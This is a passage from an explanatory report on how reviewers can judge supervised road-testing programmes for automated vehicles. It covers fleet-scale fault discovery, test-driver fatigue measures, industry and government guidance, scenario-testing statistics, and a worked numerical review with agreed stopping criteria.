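Fleets have since become large enough to test that idea. Tesla owners alone have driven about 10 billion miles with FSD. A hypothetical fleet of a million cars, each driving 20 supervised miles a day, would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in two weeks. A manufacturer with such a fleet could discard its old miles after every update and still have plenty of data.

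But people still have to find and repair the faults that the extra miles expose. If those million cars had the 10,000 rare faults, they would take three and a half days to drive the 70 million miles needed to halve their failure rate. By then the company would have recorded about 7,000 failures, which it would first have to pick out from the routine takeovers. Engineers would then have to diagnose and repair about 5,000 different faults without adding new ones.

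A bad update can also cause many failures quickly in a large fleet. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from one per million miles to one per 100,000, and owners miss one failure in 100. If all million cars receive it at once, they will have about 200 failures and two crashes a day. If only 1% receive it, they will have about 14 failures in the first week, instead of the one or two expected at the old rate. That is enough to detect the problem, and the chance of a crash that week is only about one in eight. The test works only if the first cars drive on the same kinds of road as the rest and have typical owners. Enthusiasts who volunteer for early releases may catch failures that other owners would miss.

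## Judging a test programme without a reliable rate

Developers must decide whether to test on public roads, and regulators must decide whether to let them, long before there are enough miles for a reliable crash rate. Even when the highest plausible rate is 100 or more times the lowest, a reviewer can ask for evidence about what determines the rate, agree on a limit before seeing the results, and name the events that will stop the testing.

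### Three claims about supervision

Koopman and Osyk base their safety case for road testing on three claims: the supervisor is alert and responds in time, the supervisor handles the failure adequately, and the software fails in ways and at a rate that a person can supervise. Good evidence for one claim can't make up for missing evidence for another, since even an alert driver can't correct a failure that leaves no time to react.

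A reviewer could ask for evidence like this:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Signs that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor is alert and responds in time | Video of drivers' eyes on uneventful trips; response times to staged silent failures, set against the time available | Long glances away from the road; takeovers that leave less and less time to spare |
| The supervisor handles the failure adequately | Results of staged failures on a track; replays of real takeovers | Crashes or near-crashes after prompt takeovers |
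| A person can supervise these failures | A log of failures by type, frequency and time available | Failures that leave too little time, or come so rarely that drivers stop expecting them |

Koopman (2019) argues that the pattern of failures has to be "appropriate", not that the failure rate has to be low. The developer should therefore review its safety case as failures become rarer, and should tighten supervision until the software is nearly as safe without supervision as a human driver. It will be tempted to relax supervision instead, because two people seem unnecessary in a car that seldom needs help.

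### Measures and how to check them

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, wrote the most detailed public guidance on test drivers. AVSC (2019) suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the roads and the maturity of the software. It also suggests a written limit on working hours. It acknowledges that no definitive research establishes how long a shift should be, and points to American limits for other jobs, such as eight or nine hours of flying for pilots and 11 hours of driving for truckers. Truckers steer the whole time, so their limit may be too generous for someone who only watches.

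A reviewer can check drivers' hours and breaks against the car's logs, but this shows only whether the company followed its own rule. To find out whether two hours is too long, the company would have to compare drivers' attention in the first and last half-hours of a stint.

AVSC also wants a camera or similar system to monitor the driver. If the system doesn't give warnings on the spot, the company should review the recordings periodically. The best check is for a reviewer to count long glances away from the road in randomly chosen uneventful hours. The number of violations a company happened to catch is weak evidence of how attentive its drivers are, as Uber's records before the Tempe crash showed.

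AVSC recommends at least two people in the car during early testing, with a clear division of tasks. A company can check whether the second person helps by recording how often that person's warning comes before the driver reacts.

Drivers should also practise on staged failures, in which engineers make the software fail on a closed course and the driver has to recognise the problem and take control. AVSC says companies should never stage failures on public roads, and suggests simulators for the most dangerous cases. Drivers need refresher sessions because ordinary testing seldom exercises these skills. A reviewer can ask for each driver's results, including those from months after the initial training. Good results show that a driver has the skill, but they don't establish that the driver would notice an unexpected failure during an uneventful drive.

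AVSC wants the crew to document every unplanned takeover and its outcome after each trip. A company could also replay each takeover to find how much time was left. Crash records don't distinguish a driver who brakes with 0.2 seconds to spare from one who brakes with three. Late takeovers should also be more common than crashes, so they can give an earlier warning that supervision is getting worse.

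### Waymo's fatigue framework

In 2022 Waymo published a detailed plan for keeping test drivers awake and attentive. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, trace it to a trial in 2012 and 2013, in which Google employees supervised an early highway system after two hours of training. Some fell asleep at the wheel even though they knew cameras were recording them, and every participant was clearly inattentive at some point.

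Incautious behaviour appeared in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes and in 11% of those shorter than 15. Part of that gap is due to longer sessions giving more time for a lapse. If lapses came at a constant rate and 11% of 15-minute sessions contained at least one, 61% of two-hour sessions would.

The framework has twenty countermeasures. Drivers rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale, and a score of six or more signals them to consider a break. Waymo advises employers not to use these scores to judge performance, because that would give drivers a reason to hide their tiredness.

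A camera in the car monitors the driver for drooping eyelids and head movements. When it detects fatigue, it alerts the driver and sends the video to several people elsewhere, who each rate the driver's drowsiness. They also rate videos of unflagged drivers, without knowing which drivers the camera flagged, so the flag doesn't bias their ratings. If they see serious fatigue, a supervisor contacts the driver and can have the car collected.

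When a driver has had nothing to do for a while, the car may prompt the driver with a question about driving conditions, to be answered by pressing a button on the steering wheel. If the driver doesn't answer, another question can follow, and a second miss can lead to a call from support staff or an order to pull over. Favaro and colleagues note that such tasks improve alertness only briefly. The answers would also give a company frequent data on its drivers, though answering a prompt is much easier than noticing a silent failure.

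Waymo found that a second person in the car isn't enough protection against fatigue. That person sits to the side and can't see the driver's face well. In listening sessions, drivers said they were reluctant to report a colleague or to look tired in front of one. Some timed their breaks to suit the other person, or assumed all was well until the other person spoke up.

Favaro and colleagues describe these procedures but don't report how often Waymo's drivers were drowsy, whether the raters agreed, or whether drivers missed fewer failures after the measures began. The only outcome figures come from the trial a decade earlier. They recommend overlapping measures partly because researchers haven't fully validated many of them for this job. Their framework also deals mainly with tiredness, whereas the operator in Tempe was watching television. A reviewer could reasonably treat the framework as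 a good list of things to measure, but not as evidence that the miss probability is low.

### Official guidance for test drivers

SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (J3018, 2020) is the main industry standard. SAE International revised it to include AVSC's advice. It covers prototypes at Levels 3 to 5 with a test driver aboard, so it does not apply to owners supervising Level 2 cars. It also does not cover collecting data on drivers' performance, so a company can follow it in full and still lack the data to estimate a miss probability.

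AVSC uses J3018's definition of a test driver, which requires someone who can brake, accelerate, steer and change gear from inside the car. A robotaxi monitor in the passenger seat with only a stop button would not meet this definition.

J3018 also distinguishes early prototypes from late ones, and suggests that drivers of late prototypes may need less specialised training. Favaro and colleagues warn against applying the same reasoning to fatigue, because a more capable car gives its driver less to do.

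California requires developers to test each car in controlled conditions, as close as practicable to those it will meet, before it goes on public roads. The California DMV can also bring in outside experts to review the developer's safety case. But it limits test drivers' working hours only in heavy commercial vehicles, and it asks for a fatigue assessment only for people who drive cars remotely. A safety case must cover topics such as cybersecurity, maintenance and incident response, but it doesn't have to include any measure of how well test drivers supervise.

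UK law requires a safety driver or operator who is ready and able to override the car, though not necessarily from inside it, according to the government's *Code of practice automated vehicle trialling*. That person should watch both the road and the car's systems, even when the car gives no warning. Pinsent Masons' *Driverless cars code strengthened* explains that developers should also write a detailed safety case before a trial and publish a summary. The government updated the code in June 2026 to clarify what it expects of safety drivers.

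BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), a British specification, covers safety cases for trials with a safety driver in the vehicle. This includes showing that the driver's override works well enough to count as a protection, both in emergencies and in early, precautionary takeovers.

### Scenario testing

Developers can get more data quickly by creating difficult situations instead of waiting for them. In scenario-based testing, engineers use a track or simulator to put the software into chosen situations, such as another car cutting in. However, the results are in failures per test rather than the failures per mile needed for the estimate.

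*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows that converting a failure rate per scenario into a failure rate per mile requires knowing how often each type of scenario occurs on the road. Suppose a car fails in two of 1,000 simulated cut-ins. It will fail once every 250,000 miles if it meets such a cut-in every 500 miles, but once every 25,000 miles if it meets one every 50.

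Even when a car has completed every scenario in a catalogue, nobody can calculate the remaining risk from that coverage. Scenario tests also don't always remove more risk than ordinary driving. For example, if a catalogue has 100 scenario types with the same number of tests for each, every type gets 1% of the tests. If a fault occurs in only one type, and that type makes up 0.01% of situations on the road, it comes up 100 times as often in the tests as in ordinary driving, but if it makes up 20% of situations, it comes up only a twentieth as often.

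Zhao and colleagues also give an invented example of checking a simulator against the road. A car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, and the simulator fails this test. After improvements, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and passes.

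The developer then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 2.83%. The sampling error is small with so many runs, but the simulator may still be wrong by two percentage points, so the real rate could be from 0.7% to 5.0%, at 90% confidence. The 500 road scenarios alone would give a narrower range, from 2.1% to 4.7%. The simulator would be useful only if the developer could show that its results match the road much more closely, which takes more road data. A tolerance of two percentage points would be useless for crashes, which might occur in one scenario in a million.

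Results from track tests that stage failures for supervisors are just as hard to apply to public roads, because drivers wait much less time for a failure on a track than on the road.

### A worked review

A hypothetical company wants to drive 2 million miles in a year on city streets, with one test driver in each car. Before looking at the data, the company and a reviewer agree to allow at most one crash per million miles from failures the test driver misses. This limit is half the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers, which leaves the other half for crashes with other causes. The company can run the full programme only if the upper end of its estimate for this crash rate is within the limit. If the best estimate is within the limit but the upper end is not, the company may drive a first stage of 20,000 miles with two people in each car.

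Some developers already set targets in advance. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, for example, describes twelve criteria and an internal process for keeping the remaining risk in line with such targets. The criteria and process apply to Waymo's driverless service, and the announcement doesn't give the targets.

The invented company has driven 400,000 miles with its current software, and replays showed eight simulated contacts, or one per 50,000 miles. The 95% lower bound on that rate is one per 100,000 miles, and the 95% upper bound is one per 28,000. The reviewer doubles the upper bound to one per 14,000 because replays can miss contacts.

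On a closed track, 60 of the company's test drivers, rather than the customary 20, each faced one unannounced failure, and one crashed. The estimated miss probability is 1.7%, with bounds of 0.085% and 7.7%. The reviewer doubles this upper bound too, to 15%, because drivers may be less ready on the road than on a track.

| | Lowest | Best estimate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy failure rate | One per 100,000 miles | One per 50,000 | One per 14,000 |
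| Miss probability | 0.085% | 1.7% | 15% |
| Crashes from missed failures | One per 118 million miles | One per 3 million | One per 93,000 |

The best estimate is a third of the limit, but the highest is almost eleven times it. Over 2 million miles, the company could expect anything from almost no crashes to 21. Both inputs are unlikely to be at their worst at once, but allowing for this would still leave the highest estimate at several times the limit. The reviewer therefore rejects the full programme and allows the first stage.

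Most of the uncertainty comes from the miss probability. Its highest value is about 180 times its lowest, while the highest failure rate is seven times the lowest. If the company drove ten times as far and found the same failure rate, the highest crash rate would fall only from one per 93,000 miles to one per 138,000 miles. If it staged ten times as many failures and drivers missed the same share, the highest crash rate would fall to one per 250,000 miles.

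Neither result would meet the limit. Even with unlimited data of both kinds, the reviewer's two doublings would leave the highest rate at one per 750,000 miles. The company therefore also needs to find out how well its track results apply to the road.

The first stage can help with that. At an average of 20 mph, 20,000 miles would yield 1,000 hours of video. The company could use it to compare how often drivers look away on the road and on the track. The comparison would be imperfect because a driver may behave differently without a colleague in the car. Even at the highest crash rate, the chance of a crash from a missed failure during this stage is about one in five.

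The company and the reviewer also agree on what will stop the testing:

- A crash after a failure that the driver missed or handled badly. The whole fleet stops until the reviewer has seen the video and logs.
- Three simulated contacts. At the best estimate, the chance of three or more in 20,000 miles is less than 1%, so the software has probably become worse or the estimate was wrong.
- A takeover with less than half a second to spare.
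- Random video checks that show drivers looking away for more than two seconds at a time more often than they did on the track.
- A change to the software, the roads or the crew that could affect safety. Testing resumes when the company has redone the estimate.

In a longer programme, the company should also pause for a review if the car goes much further than expected without a failure, since drivers may be less attentive by then than when the company measured their attention.

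### Procedures that hide a risk

Critics can object that a safety case makes a dangerous programme look safe. Uber had trained its operators, banned phones and put cameras in its cars before the crash in Tempe. The usual language of safety assurance makes this mistake more likely. TRL's *Trialling organisation guidance*, written for British trials, defines safety assurance as demonstrating that a vehicle has the processes and controls needed to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. A reviewer who reads a list of twenty countermeasures may feel reassured even if nobody has measured how much they reduce risk.

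The objection holds for safety cases that only list procedures, but it is weaker against a case that has to meet a numerical limit. In the worked review, breaks and cameras counted only if they lowered the measured miss probability, and the company failed even though its best estimate was good. Rejecting every safety case until the crash rate is known would rule out supervised testing, because developers need road miles to measure the rate.

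Setting a numerical limit still requires judgment. No data supported the reviewer's decision to double the two upper bounds, and a company keen to start testing would argue for smaller allowances. The reviewer also has to trust the company's replays and track results. Somebody independent of the company should therefore set the allowances before the results come in and have access to the raw video. In the United States, federal regulators don't require this kind of review before a test begins. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended mandatory safety assessments before testing, but BTW Media (2026) reports that those recommendations were still open in July 2026.
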